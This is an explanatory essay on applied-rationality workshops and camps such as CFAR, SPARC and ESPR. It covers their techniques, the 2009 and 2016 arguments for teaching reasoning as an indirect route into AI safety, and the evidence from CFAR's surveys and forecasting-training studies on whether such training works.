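# Teaching general rationality skills as an indirect route into AI safety

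## What are these programs, and what do they teach?

Applied rationality is practical training in forming accurate beliefs and acting on one's goals. Since 2011 a small group of organizations, first in California and later also in Europe, has taught it to adults in residential workshops and to mathematically gifted teenagers in free summer camps. Much of the teaching would fit in a course on time management or introductory statistics.

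Several founders of these programs also worked on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The worry is that developers may build systems that are better than people at planning and research, that these systems may pursue aims nobody intended, and that nobody will then be able to stop them. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce this risk. Some organizers taught general reasoning as an indirect route into AI safety, hoping that people who learned to think better would join the field or, if they were already in it, do better work.

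### The organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is the oldest of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its staff at first worked on designing safe, or "friendly", AI. By 2024 they had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and turned to governance and public communication.

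The institute ran a Rationality Minicamp in 2011. Its strategic plan from that year, found by a contributor to the forum thread *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization from MIRI*, called for a new organization to teach these skills. The new organization's articles of incorporation, dated July 18, 2011, name it the Feynman Foundation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates its legal change of name to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to July 10, 2012, and lists three more minicamps between May and July of that year. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the institute and its rivals, dates the spin-off to late 2012.

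According to CFAR's *Mission* page, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the organization in 2012. The magazine profile *58 minutes with Julia Galef* describes Salamon as a mathematician, Critch as a research scientist, Smith (who also appears in print as Michael Smith) as a mathematics and science educator, and Galef as a podcast host.

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) also first ran in 2012. When Critch was looking for help with the second year's curriculum, he named the organizers as CFAR and two doctoral students, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, both of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. SPARC also overlapped with MIRI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded CFAR and the camps, listed Critch as a curriculum consultant to SPARC, a cofounder of CFAR and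 a research fellow at MIRI.

SPARC's European counterpart began in 2016 as EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* records $120,000 for the pilot, an eight-day camp that CFAR was to run on SPARC's model. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, the camp became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) in 2017 and moved its operations to Czechia in 2019. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague that holds several camps a year in Europe and Asia, now runs it.

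### A CFAR workshop

CFAR stopped holding its standard workshops after 2020 and announced new ones in 2025. In CFAR's announcement, Salamon promised a "familiar form factor" of four and a half days, from Wednesday evening to Sunday night or Monday morning, with about 25 participants and five instructors. Most participants sleep in one large house, usually in shared rooms. They take classes together, do many of the exercises in pairs, and keep talking over meals and into the evening. Group size has varied. In *The Happiness Code*, a New York Times Magazine report, Kahn (2016) described three dozen people, most of them programmers in their twenties, in a rented house in San Leandro.

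Salamon wrote that the length gives people about two days to get used to a set of strangers and leaves two and a half for unusually earnest conversation. She also holds that people let themselves think in certain ways only when others around them are doing so, which would make the house and the people in it part of the method.

CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop from 2012 to 2020. It offered refunds to participants who later decided the workshop had not been worth it. SFist's *Debug My Brain* (2016) ridiculed the price and the living conditions, but also reported that Facebook and the Thiel Fellowship had hired CFAR. The new workshops cost between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income.

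In those years, by Salamon's count, CFAR held about sixty retreats of four days or longer. She puts attendance at "close to two thousand" for these retreats and "about 1800" for events of at least four and a half days. The difference may come from rounding or from the shorter events, and both figures imply an average of about 30 to 33 people per event. Her count includes retreats "of various kinds", so not everyone in these totals attended the standard workshop.

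### Three techniques

A trigger-action plan is an if-then rule that a person sets in advance for their own behavior. CFAR adapted it from psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's research on what he named implementation intentions. Much of what people do each day follows automatic sequences, in which one event triggers the next action without much thought. Someone who wants to behave differently can therefore look for the moment when the sequence goes wrong and attach a new action to that moment.

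A person who wants more exercise but takes the elevator at work every morning might plan, "When I go inside, I'll take the stairs." This plan is weak because going inside is a vague trigger, while the feel of the metal door handle is hard to mistake. Climbing the stairs also takes effort, so the plan can fail even when the person remembers it. CFAR's instructors used to teach actions of that size, but when they followed up, they found that participants had often learned to touch the handle, feel guilty, and scold themselves all the way up in the elevator. The instructors settled on a smaller action, which is to look at the stairwell on feeling the handle. The glance interrupts the routine long enough for the person to recall the goal and decide. If the person still never takes the stairs after two weeks of glancing, the problem is the chosen action or some inner reluctance, and the person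 needs a different tool.

Goal factoring is one tool for examining what an action is for. A person picks something they do, lists every goal it serves, and looks for easier ways to reach the same goals. CFAR's handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* uses the example of Valentine Smith, who in CFAR's early days was also teaching, writing dissertations and commuting between two cities, and had come to resent the hours he spent grading.

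He first listed what grading achieved. It gave students feedback, showed him how well he was teaching, motivated the class, and signaled that he was caring and competent. Then he applied a "button test", asking himself whether he would press a magic button that delivered all of this without any grading. He hesitated, took that as a sign that he had missed some goals, and added two more. Once a second test seemed to confirm that the list was complete, he wrote down alternatives without requiring them to be sensible. He could pay a grader, switch to multiple-choice tests, or hand out grades at random and see whether dealing with the complaints took less time. He settled on having students work each problem in black pen, then correct it in red pen against a solution on the board before starting the next. After a few rounds of adjustment, this met all of his goals with much less effort.

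Before starting, the person is supposed to accept that they may reach any answer, including keeping the old habit. The procedure doesn't refer to any cause, but a person can apply it to a degree or a career as easily as to a stack of exams. A lesson with no mention of AI can therefore still lead someone to change what they work on.

The third technique is calibration. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their record, so that about nine in ten of the claims they give 90% turn out to be true. To practice, someone answers a question such as whether Japan has more than 100 million inhabitants, gives a probability that their answer is right, and then checks it. After many questions, they can see whether they tend to be over- or underconfident. In *Things SPARC*, Chen, a former student and counselor at SPARC, says he learned there how to tell being 90% confident from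 being 70% confident.

The Brier score puts a number on such forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event occurs, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it doesn't occur, the first scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.25 again. A confident forecast therefore scores better than a cautious one when it is right, but much worse when it is wrong. The last column below gives each forecast's average score over many events whose true chance is 80%.

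| Stated probability | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast always has the best expected score. If the true chance is q, the expected score for forecasting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. A single question is weak evidence of skill, because a poor forecaster can be lucky, so comparisons need averages over many questions.

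The score also rewards knowledge, which calibration alone does not require. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones will get a lower score, which is better.

### A session at the camps

Christiano's slides, *SPARC*, describe a 12-day camp where 30 high school students have 30 hours of class. Labs, other activities and a great deal of discussion take up much of the remaining time. He sorts the topics into mathematics and computer science, "decision-making and being a human", and "the world outside". The students already excel at quantitative problems when they arrive, and the camp encourages them to apply the same rigor to a much wider range of subjects.

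Other participants and staff give examples under each of the three headings. Chen's mathematical example is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The softer classes he lists include posture, "aversion factoring" (working out why you aren't exercising, for example, and fixing the problem), and expanding comfort zones, for which he learned to climb trees. Critch wanted students to have mathematical tools for the outside world, such as for judging how risky a public policy is or how efficient a charity is. Chen attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counselor in 2015. In 2018 he added a warning that the camp had since changed direction substantially.

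The programs' format has changed less. Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, a funding appeal, describes a ten-day program for roughly 30 students that costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year. SPARC now includes classes on AI safety and a "Fermithon" to improve students' calibration. ESPR also takes about 30 students, aged 16 to 19, for ten days. They work with about a dozen staff on subjects including cryptography, game theory, communication skills, judgment under uncertainty and AI.

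Donors pay for both camps, which are free to students. Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal grant of $560,000 over two years for SPARC, and EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* lists $510,000 in support from the same funder for ESPR by July 2022. At CFAR workshops, by contrast, most participants paid and could ask for a refund. The camps have to satisfy their funders as well as their students, and the two groups may want different things.

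### Three kinds of program

Some programs teach reasoning without aiming to advance a cause. A company that trains its analysts in forecasting, for example, wants better forecasts and isn't concerned with how the analysts use the skill in their private lives.

Other programs have an AI-safety purpose and state it. CFAR staff took part in a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). In the discussion under CFAR's 2025 announcement, someone who worked on the series described the workshops as "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI", and said that this was stated on the website and that the workshops formed part of an extended job interview. FABRIC's Program on AI and Reasoning, a sister camp to ESPR, comes close because AI is in its name, but naming a subject discloses less than stating an aim. The ESPR team's notice *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by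 June 12th* lists AI safety among the topics, between mathematical logic and styles of communication, and a reader could not tell from the list whether the organizers hope students will pursue careers in AI safety.

The dispute is about the remaining kind of program, whose organizers have an AI-safety purpose but don't state it, and about which programs are of this kind. A former student at SPARC wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around CFAR had started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA", and that its focus had since widened. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) This account of the camp's origin is secondhand. To classify SPARC or any other program, one would also have to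 know what its organizers wanted in a given year and what they told applicants. The same organization can run programs of different kinds, as CFAR's part in AIRCS shows, and a program can change kind as its staff and funders change.

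## Why teach general reasoning instead of arguing for AI safety directly?

Yudkowsky made the early case for the indirect route in two March 2009 essays on LessWrong, the rationality forum he founded. He hoped to create more people who could appreciate unfamiliar causes, including his own. Salamon made a different case in December 2016, when CFAR announced AI safety as its focus. She mainly wanted to improve the thinking of people who already worked on AI risk or were close to it.

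### Two essays from 2009

Yudkowsky's *Raising the Sanity Waterline* is about religion and does not mention AI. He regarded religious belief as a symptom of a wider failure to reason well, and argued that the failure would remain if every religion disappeared overnight. So he asked what true and useful things one could teach that are not about religion but would still cause students to lose their faith.

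He turned the question into a thought experiment. The teacher may not mention religion or hint at it, and every example has to come from another subject. Five years later, someone surveys the students and a control group to count how many in each have given up their religion. Any direct attack on religion in the classroom would invalidate the result.

His proposed syllabus included the rules of probability, Occam's razor (preferring simpler explanations), the pressure to conform, and the difference between a real answer and a phrase that only stops people from asking. He thought a four-credit undergraduate course could introduce nearly all of it, and he took religious Nobel laureates such as Robert Aumann as evidence that even eminent scientists had not mastered the material. The "sanity waterline" is the general level of these skills in a society, and in the metaphor, religion is submerged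 once the water rises far enough. The metaphor works as long as particular skills prevent particular mistakes, even if false beliefs don't line up from most to least absurd.

Yudkowsky gave no results, and he assumed that religion is false, so he treated leaving it as correcting an error. The same experiment for AI risk would count how many students had come to worry about AI. Those students would have to form a new belief about a future technology, not just drop a badly supported one, and that requires facts about AI that a course on probability does not teach. A control group would still be necessary, because some people come to worry about AI without any training.

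In the second essay, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky explained why someone with a cause would teach reasoning. He wrote that some causes take "a little more rationality than usual" to appreciate, even for a sympathetic bystander. He named atheism and marijuana legalization, and called his own institute an unusually extreme case. After years of making slow progress, he had turned to creating rationalists instead. He also held that the human brain cannot grasp large stakes, which would make it especially hard to campaign about human extinction.

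He did not expect all of these rationalists to join him. "You can't capture all the value you create," he wrote, warning that trying to do so could have bad side effects. Advocates of each cause would contribute to shared teaching material, avoid promoting their own cause while teaching, and gain some supporters from the other groups' efforts.

Causes can gain more supporters if they all teach general reasoning than if they all advocate directly. As a hypothetical example, suppose five causes have equal budgets. Each can spend its budget on direct advocacy and gain 10 supporters, or on teaching and produce 100 better reasoners, of whom 3 join each of the five causes and 85 join none. If all five teach, each gains 15 supporters. If only one teaches, it gains 3 from its budget and would have done better to advocate. But a cause that advocates while the other four teach gains 10 + 12 = 22, so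 each cause has an incentive to leave the teaching to the others.

Yudkowsky foresaw a similar commons problem, in which some group refuses to share the rationalists it creates. He proposed that the people who run the common material stop mentioning that group's project. By the same numbers, a cause that funds the teaching alone needs at least 10 of its 100 students to join before teaching matches advocacy. Its organizers then have a motive to watch how many join.

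As part of the plan, Yudkowsky also wanted most rationalist projects to present themselves as "a cool thing you can do" and to argue about which was best in a specialized forum. He reported that the X-Prize Foundation had done very well by pitching itself to donors that way, while another organization had had little success telling people that supporting it was the best thing they could do. He argued that people do not treat their money as one pool, so hearing about another good cause may lead them to give more in total.

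Teaching people to reason better helps a cause only if its case survives their scrutiny. When MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality* reposted the essay for discussion, a commenter pointed out that more rationality would harm many movements. Yudkowsky was betting that the case for AI safety would survive.

### Salamon's bottleneck argument

Salamon published her argument on December 3, 2016, in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. It runs roughly as follows.

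1. If anyone ever builds general AI, the consequences will be enormous, and making it safe is an unsolved research problem.
2. Nobody today has opinions that other people could simply copy and thereby solve the problem.
3. Additional people who endorse or act on such opinions therefore help less than better thinking would. The bottleneck is "our collective epistemology", meaning how well people form beliefs, both individually and as a group.
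4. An organization that wants to help should spread thinking skills and leave its own conclusions aside.
5. It should concentrate on the relatively small groups of people who are tackling the problem.

She named three such groups: graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about the problem and wanted to think better; students and others in effective altruism who were choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how thinking succeeds in a domain as confusing as AI safety. She asked readers who might have preferred lessons for themselves whether they would rather have bad rationality skills or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them.

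Probability helps explain the third step, though Salamon did not use it. If one person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and a thousand others copy the answer, the group's chance of being right is still 60%. If 101 people each have a 60% chance and answer independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding people therefore helps when they are better than chance and think independently, and does harm when they are worse than chance. A field chooses its directions partly by what most of its members believe, although researchers do not settle technical problems by vote. Talking in a house together for four days might make each person more accurate but also make their errors more alike.

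The step from "unsolved" to "bottlenecked by thinking" is the weakest in the argument. Research on an unsolved problem could just as well be limited by a shortage of researchers, money, or access to the companies that build AI. Suppose that progress depends on the number of researchers, N, and the quality of their thinking, q. If progress equals the smaller of the two, in suitable units, and q is smaller, then adding researchers doesn't help and Salamon is right. If progress equals N × q, doubling the number of researchers helps as much as doubling the quality of their thinking, and the better investment is whichever costs less. Salamon's post contains no data to show which case holds.

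She was also comparing better thinking with support for a "viewpoint disconnected from its derivation". Capable newcomers who work through the arguments unaided differ from such supporters, and her post gives no reason to think the field had enough of these newcomers.

The second step can become outdated. By 2024, MIRI's staff had a conclusion about further AI development that they wanted others to adopt. If safety depends on laws or treaties, the number of supporters matters even if most of them could not reconstruct the argument.

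There is still a case for emphasizing reasoning. An earlier LessWrong post, *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help*, distinguishes tasks by the feedback they offer. A person who wants to sculpt can easily get rich feedback from the clay, so they hardly need to reason. They can try many approaches, copy good sculptors, and keep whatever works. Nobody can practice on an AI catastrophe this way, so people who want to prevent one have to rely much more on argument.

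In a comment on Salamon's December 12 follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, an alumnus of a 2011 minicamp raised the same lack of feedback as an objection. Laypeople and people who work on global warming can all check the average temperature. People who work on AI risk have no such number, so it is hard to tell whether a new thinking technique has helped them. The lack of feedback therefore makes good reasoning more valuable in AI safety, but it also makes it harder to find out whether a workshop has improved anyone's reasoning.

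### Brier boosting and signal boosting

Salamon called her strategy "Brier boosting", after the Brier score for probability forecasts. It succeeds when people's predictions become more accurate, even if they end up disagreeing with their teachers. The alternative was "signal boosting", which she also called outreach or raising awareness. It means getting as many people as possible to adopt one's current opinions. She admitted that signal boosting was tempting, because everyone thinks they are right, including CFAR's staff.

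One commenter under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* objected that "boosting" in the emblem suggests the wrong direction, because a better forecaster has a lower Brier score. Another thought this harmless, because people also speak of boosting a software bug from Priority 3 to Priority 1. A third thought the idea already had a name, the Socratic method.

The more substantial complaint was that the Brier score treats small probabilities badly. The commenter who raised it preferred the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. In his example, four people gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001 to an event that then occurred.

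| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.82 |

Intuitively, the second forecast is slightly worse than the first, and the fourth is far worse than the third. Yet the Brier scores of the first two differ by 0.11, while those of the last two differ by only about 0.02. The logarithmic scores differ by 0.22 for the first two and 9.21 for the last two.

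In his other example, a basketball player takes three free throws. One observer gives each throw a 90% chance of going in. A second observer agrees, treats the throws as independent, and gives a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 that all three go in. The two observers hold the same view. If all three throws go in, the first observer's Brier scores add up to 3 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.03, while the second observer's score is (1 − 0.729)² ≈ 0.073. Under the logarithmic rule both get about 0.32, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

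Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, the expected score for forecasting p is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. The logarithmic score is much harsher, though. Someone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, whereas a single Brier score cannot exceed 1.

The difference matters for a field that studies rare disasters. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 1% chance of it means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. A person's choice of career might depend on which figure is right, yet the two forecasts get almost the same Brier score. Trainers can't use either rule to score a forecast of human extinction directly, since nobody would be left to record the score if it came true. They can only score people on other questions and hope the skill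 carries over.

### Conversion and improvement

The indirect route has two versions. In the first, training leads new people to care about AI risk. In the second, it helps people who already work on AI risk think better. Yudkowsky's 2009 essays fit the first version, though he was content for most of his students to work on other things. Salamon's argument supports the second, because a program gains little by spreading opinions if nobody has any worth copying.

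Others valued CFAR as a way to convert people to AI safety. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon reported that several people had told her CFAR should stay cause-neutral because AI safety was incredibly important, and an explicit focus on AI might put off people who would otherwise come. One commenter credited CFAR with drawing people to the Bay Area, summed up its appeal as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk), and worried that the new focus would attract fewer people. Someone replied that this was fine as long as those who did come were more relevant to AI safety.

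In practice, the two versions overlap. Salamon's audience included effective altruists who had not yet settled on a career, and some of them might choose AI safety after a workshop. A later funding appeal, *Rationality as an EA cause area*, uses both versions. It credits LessWrong with supplying AI safety researchers, which is a point about who joined the field, and with originating many of the field's early ideas, which is a point about how well they thought.

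The versions need different premises to hold.

| Premise | Conversion version | Improvement version |
|---|---|---|
| The training works | Needed, strongly enough to change what people care about | Needed, strongly enough to improve research or policy work |
| People who reason well conclude that AI risk deserves their effort | Needed | Not needed, because participants already think so |
| Teachers can keep their own conclusion out of the lessons | Needed, or the program is ordinary persuasion | Needed for disputed questions within AI safety |
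| Poor thinking is what holds the field back | Not needed | Needed |

A program could be justified even if only a small share of its students took up AI safety, as long as that share were clearly larger than among similar people who had no training. Yudkowsky's control group would provide that comparison. The premise that good reasoners converge on AI risk can also fail if the risk is smaller than recruiters believe. In that case, good training should lead students to turn the cause down, and a program that really teaches reasoning has to count this as a success.

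If teachers let their belief that AI safety matters slip into the lessons, a program may still produce recruits, perhaps even more of them, but its organizers can no longer cite those recruits as evidence that clear thinking leads to AI safety. In a program meant to improve the reasoning of people who already agree about the cause, the risk is that teachers pass on their own view of which research is promising, which would amount to signal boosting.

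One commenter on the follow-up post used an example to explain what keeping a conclusion out would involve. Alice favors high taxes and heavy regulation, and Bob, a libertarian, asks her what she knows about a government policy. She can give him the evidence for her own side, everything relevant she knows, or whatever someone with Bob's assumptions would find credible. The commenter understood Salamon to be promising the second or third. Both are harder than they sound because Alice has to judge what is relevant, and her politics may affect that judgment without her noticing.

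In a discussion of CFAR's mission started by Zolayvar (2016), Salamon wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help in saying this more clearly. One reading is that rationality training can help with existential risk only if the people who develop it follow the subject wherever it leads. If they kept only the techniques that made AI risk look important, they could not help researchers find their own mistakes.

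### Does knowledge of AI matter more?

Salamon's post *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* said that CFAR looked for participants who would affect AI safety for the better if they had more rationality skills, and who could train those skills with CFAR. A commenter questioned whether anyone met the first condition, doubting that general thinking skill was what AI safety lacked. The commenter argued that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI, and since they have already succeeded at something difficult, they are presumably not bad at thinking.

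Another commenter replied that expertise in AI mostly shows raw intelligence and a certain kind of curiosity, and that plenty of very intelligent people hardly think about their own thinking. The commenter said they themselves knew a lot of mathematics because they were bright and had teachers who pushed them, but had never asked where to aim their curiosity or how to learn faster.

The objector answered that domain knowledge matters more than raw intelligence or generic thinking skill, and claimed that "all the evidence" supported this, but cited none. The objector also argued that if AI safety needed philosophy, the obvious step was to bring AI experts and philosophers together, as medical ethics does with doctors and philosophers.

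The other commenter then suggested a mistake that expertise would not prevent. AI researchers who admitted that AI was dangerous would have to admit the same of their own work, so they would be more comfortable dismissing the worry. The objector replied that a safety researcher has a motive to believe in the danger, because without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both motives are plausible, and pointing them out does not settle who is right about AI. If anything, the exchange is a reason to train people on both sides to examine their motives, provided that such training works.

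The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described leading a team that was preparing a high school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After a year, the members estimated how much longer they would need, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

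The commenter told the story to show that experts, even experts on bad planning, often fail to apply what they know to their own affairs. Another reader was more pessimistic, arguing that if Kahneman himself could fall for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, then teachers of rationality probably can't improve anyone. A third objected that knowing about a bias might make people less prone to it without making them immune. Another comment suggested, as a commercial test, that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune by teaching software companies.

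The story bears on the original objection in a way the commenters did not mention, because the team needed both subject knowledge and general knowledge about forecasting to see its position. The curriculum expert knew how such projects usually go, but he did not think to use that knowledge in his own estimate. Kahneman, who knew about a general error in forecasting, asked the question that brought it out. The expert's figures should have stopped the project, but the team did not act on them.

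If general skill works mainly by prompting people to use what they know, the objection is a limited problem for the improvement version, since a machine learning researcher at a CFAR workshop already knows the facts and may need to ask better questions. The objection is more serious for the conversion version, especially at the camps. A mathematically gifted sixteen-year-old can learn to ask good questions about AI without knowing enough to answer them, and must then get the facts from someone else. The instructors are the most convenient source.

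## Does rationality training make people reason better?

Short lessons in one narrow skill, such as forecasting, make people better at that skill, and randomized experiments support this. The evidence for residential workshops is much weaker. A year after attending a CFAR workshop, participants said their work and lives were going better, but CFAR never showed that they reasoned better.

### CFAR's before-and-after study

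*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) reports CFAR's largest attempt to measure its own effect. Keys, then a research associate at CFAR, asked everyone who came to a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to fill in a survey roughly a week beforehand, and 196 people did. About a year later, 135 of them (69%) answered a second survey. Their average age at the start was 27.

The questions covered well-being, personality, behavior and productivity. The outcomes that matter most for the indirect route are participants' impact on the world and the accuracy of their beliefs. Keys noted that CFAR also hoped to improve these, but that the study did not focus on either.

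He expressed each change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the answers on the first survey. An effect of 0.3 would move a typical participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group. The table gives some of his results.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans projects well and finishes them | 0.45 | Yes |
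| Emotions help rather than hinder goals | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding techniques that help | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Confidence in handling challenges | 0.16 | Yes |
| Score on a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases, flaws and strategies | 0.02 | No |
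| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 measures in Keys's summary, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would have produced about one significant result at the 5% threshold he used, so participants' answers did shift. But all 13 measures are participants' descriptions of themselves. For example, they said they now found a helpful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98, and they also judged whether a technique had helped. Income and working hours, which are harder to misjudge, stayed about the same, although a year may be too short for better habits to raise anyone's pay.

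### The reasoning tests

The survey also contained four short reasoning tests. To keep people from doing better just because they remembered a question, Keys gave each test to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterward. This halved the sample and meant the before and after scores came from different people.

One test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Solving the puzzle takes the patience to work through both cases rather than give the tempting answer that nobody can tell without knowing whether Anne is married.

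The share of people answering correctly rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterward. With about 61 people in each half, the margin of error on that nine-point difference is roughly 17 points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, Keys would have needed more than 400 people in each half.

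The other tests covered calibration, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it) and framing (giving different answers to the same question when its wording changes). Keys found no statistically significant bias on any of these, even among people who had not yet attended a workshop. With no measurable bias at the start, the survey could not have detected a reduction, so these results leave open whether the workshops improved reasoning.

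### What the design cannot rule out

The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of a workshop from the effects of other events in participants' lives that year. For instance, satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58% to 67%, which could have happened without the workshop, since people in their twenties often find partners.

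Keys looked for signs that participants would have improved anyway. Conscientiousness does rise during people's twenties, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, far less than the 0.24 he measured. The interval between surveys ranged from 190 to 564 days. If steady growth explained the improvement, people with longer intervals should have improved more, but they had not.

That check does not account for people who sign up during a bad period and then recover. They could recover within six months, before the second survey, and this would look just like a lasting benefit of the workshop. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. On a scale from −10 to 10, their guesses ran from −4 to 3 and averaged slightly on the high side. He added that many people sign up months in advance, which gives them time to recover before the first survey.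 Both points help a little, but a control group would have addressed the problem directly.

The 61 people who never answered the second survey are a smaller worry. If none of them had changed, the effects for the full group would be 69% as large, and the largest would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. For the last two workshops, CFAR pressed people who hadn't answered until 88% had replied, and the average improvement on a combined measure was the same as in the whole sample.

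Self-report is a harder problem to solve. CFAR taught people to anticipate obstacles in their plans, and of the four survey items on projects, the one about anticipating obstacles showed the largest gain. Participants may have started doing this or only learned that it was the right answer. Keys himself gave less weight to this result and to the one about helpful emotions. He was also surveying participants' friends, who could report whether they had noticed any change.

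CFAR ran a small randomized trial in the summer of 2012, admitting 15 applicants at random and keeping 17 as controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly increased. Keys reports significant gains in confidence and emotional stability, but he warns that measuring many outcomes in a small sample makes false positives more likely and exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. A trial this small can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is more than twice the largest effect in the later study.

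The staff knew this in advance and used the trial mainly to choose hypotheses for later tests. Before the workshop, they also interviewed participants about intellectual topics and rated their reasoning. The ratings were unreliable, so the staff never repeated the interview.

### Measuring careers instead of reasoning

The LessWrong discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* describes a different measure that CFAR used in May 2016. CFAR surveyed its alumni and counted those with an "increase in expected impact". To qualify, a person had to be on a path that CFAR's staff judged high-impact and substantially better than the old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. Of the participants surveyed, 18% qualified.

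The post's author objected that alumni had to reconstruct the workshop's effects on them from memory, and that nobody could compare the figure with other programs' results because CFAR had invented the measure. The figure also depends on what the staff considered a good use of a life. Someone who moved into a field the staff favored could qualify without reasoning any better than before, so the figure is better evidence about the conversion version of the indirect route than about whether alumni reasoned better.

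The author suggested Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. A commenter replied that attempts to train the ability it measures have nearly all failed. Keys, who joined the discussion, agreed that a person could get much better at solving practical problems with little or no change in their score.

Keys did not think a definitive measure of rationality existed or was likely to appear soon. He regarded the standard psychological scales as a check that the workshop was doing something. They were little use for improving a class, because the results came months later, it took several workshops to distinguish an effect from noise, and the effect of one lesson could not be separated from that of the rest of the program.

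### What short, narrow training achieves

Forecasting avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can eventually check predictions against what happened. The Good Judgment Project, a university research team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the U.S. intelligence community. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics, and the team scored these forecasts with the Brier rule.

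In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams. Trained volunteers learned to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. They were better calibrated than untrained volunteers and better at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Working in teams also helped.

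Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, measured the effect of forecasting training over four years of tournaments. The training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with the control group. A forecaster who would otherwise have averaged 0.20 would score between about 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but it recurred from year to year and required less than an hour of training.

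The benefit carried over to questions the lesson had not covered and held up over months-long tournament seasons. But the task stayed the same, and someone else had already picked the question, worded it precisely and set a deadline. A student choosing a career, or a researcher choosing a problem, has to do those things alone and may never learn whether the choice was right.

Other researchers have trained people to resist particular biases. In two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had participants either play a computer game or watch a video. One experiment covered confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes), blindness to one's own biases, and the habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character instead of their situation. The other covered anchoring, judging likelihood by resemblance, and assuming that others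 think as one does. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both times. The games gave people practice and personal feedback, which may explain their advantage.

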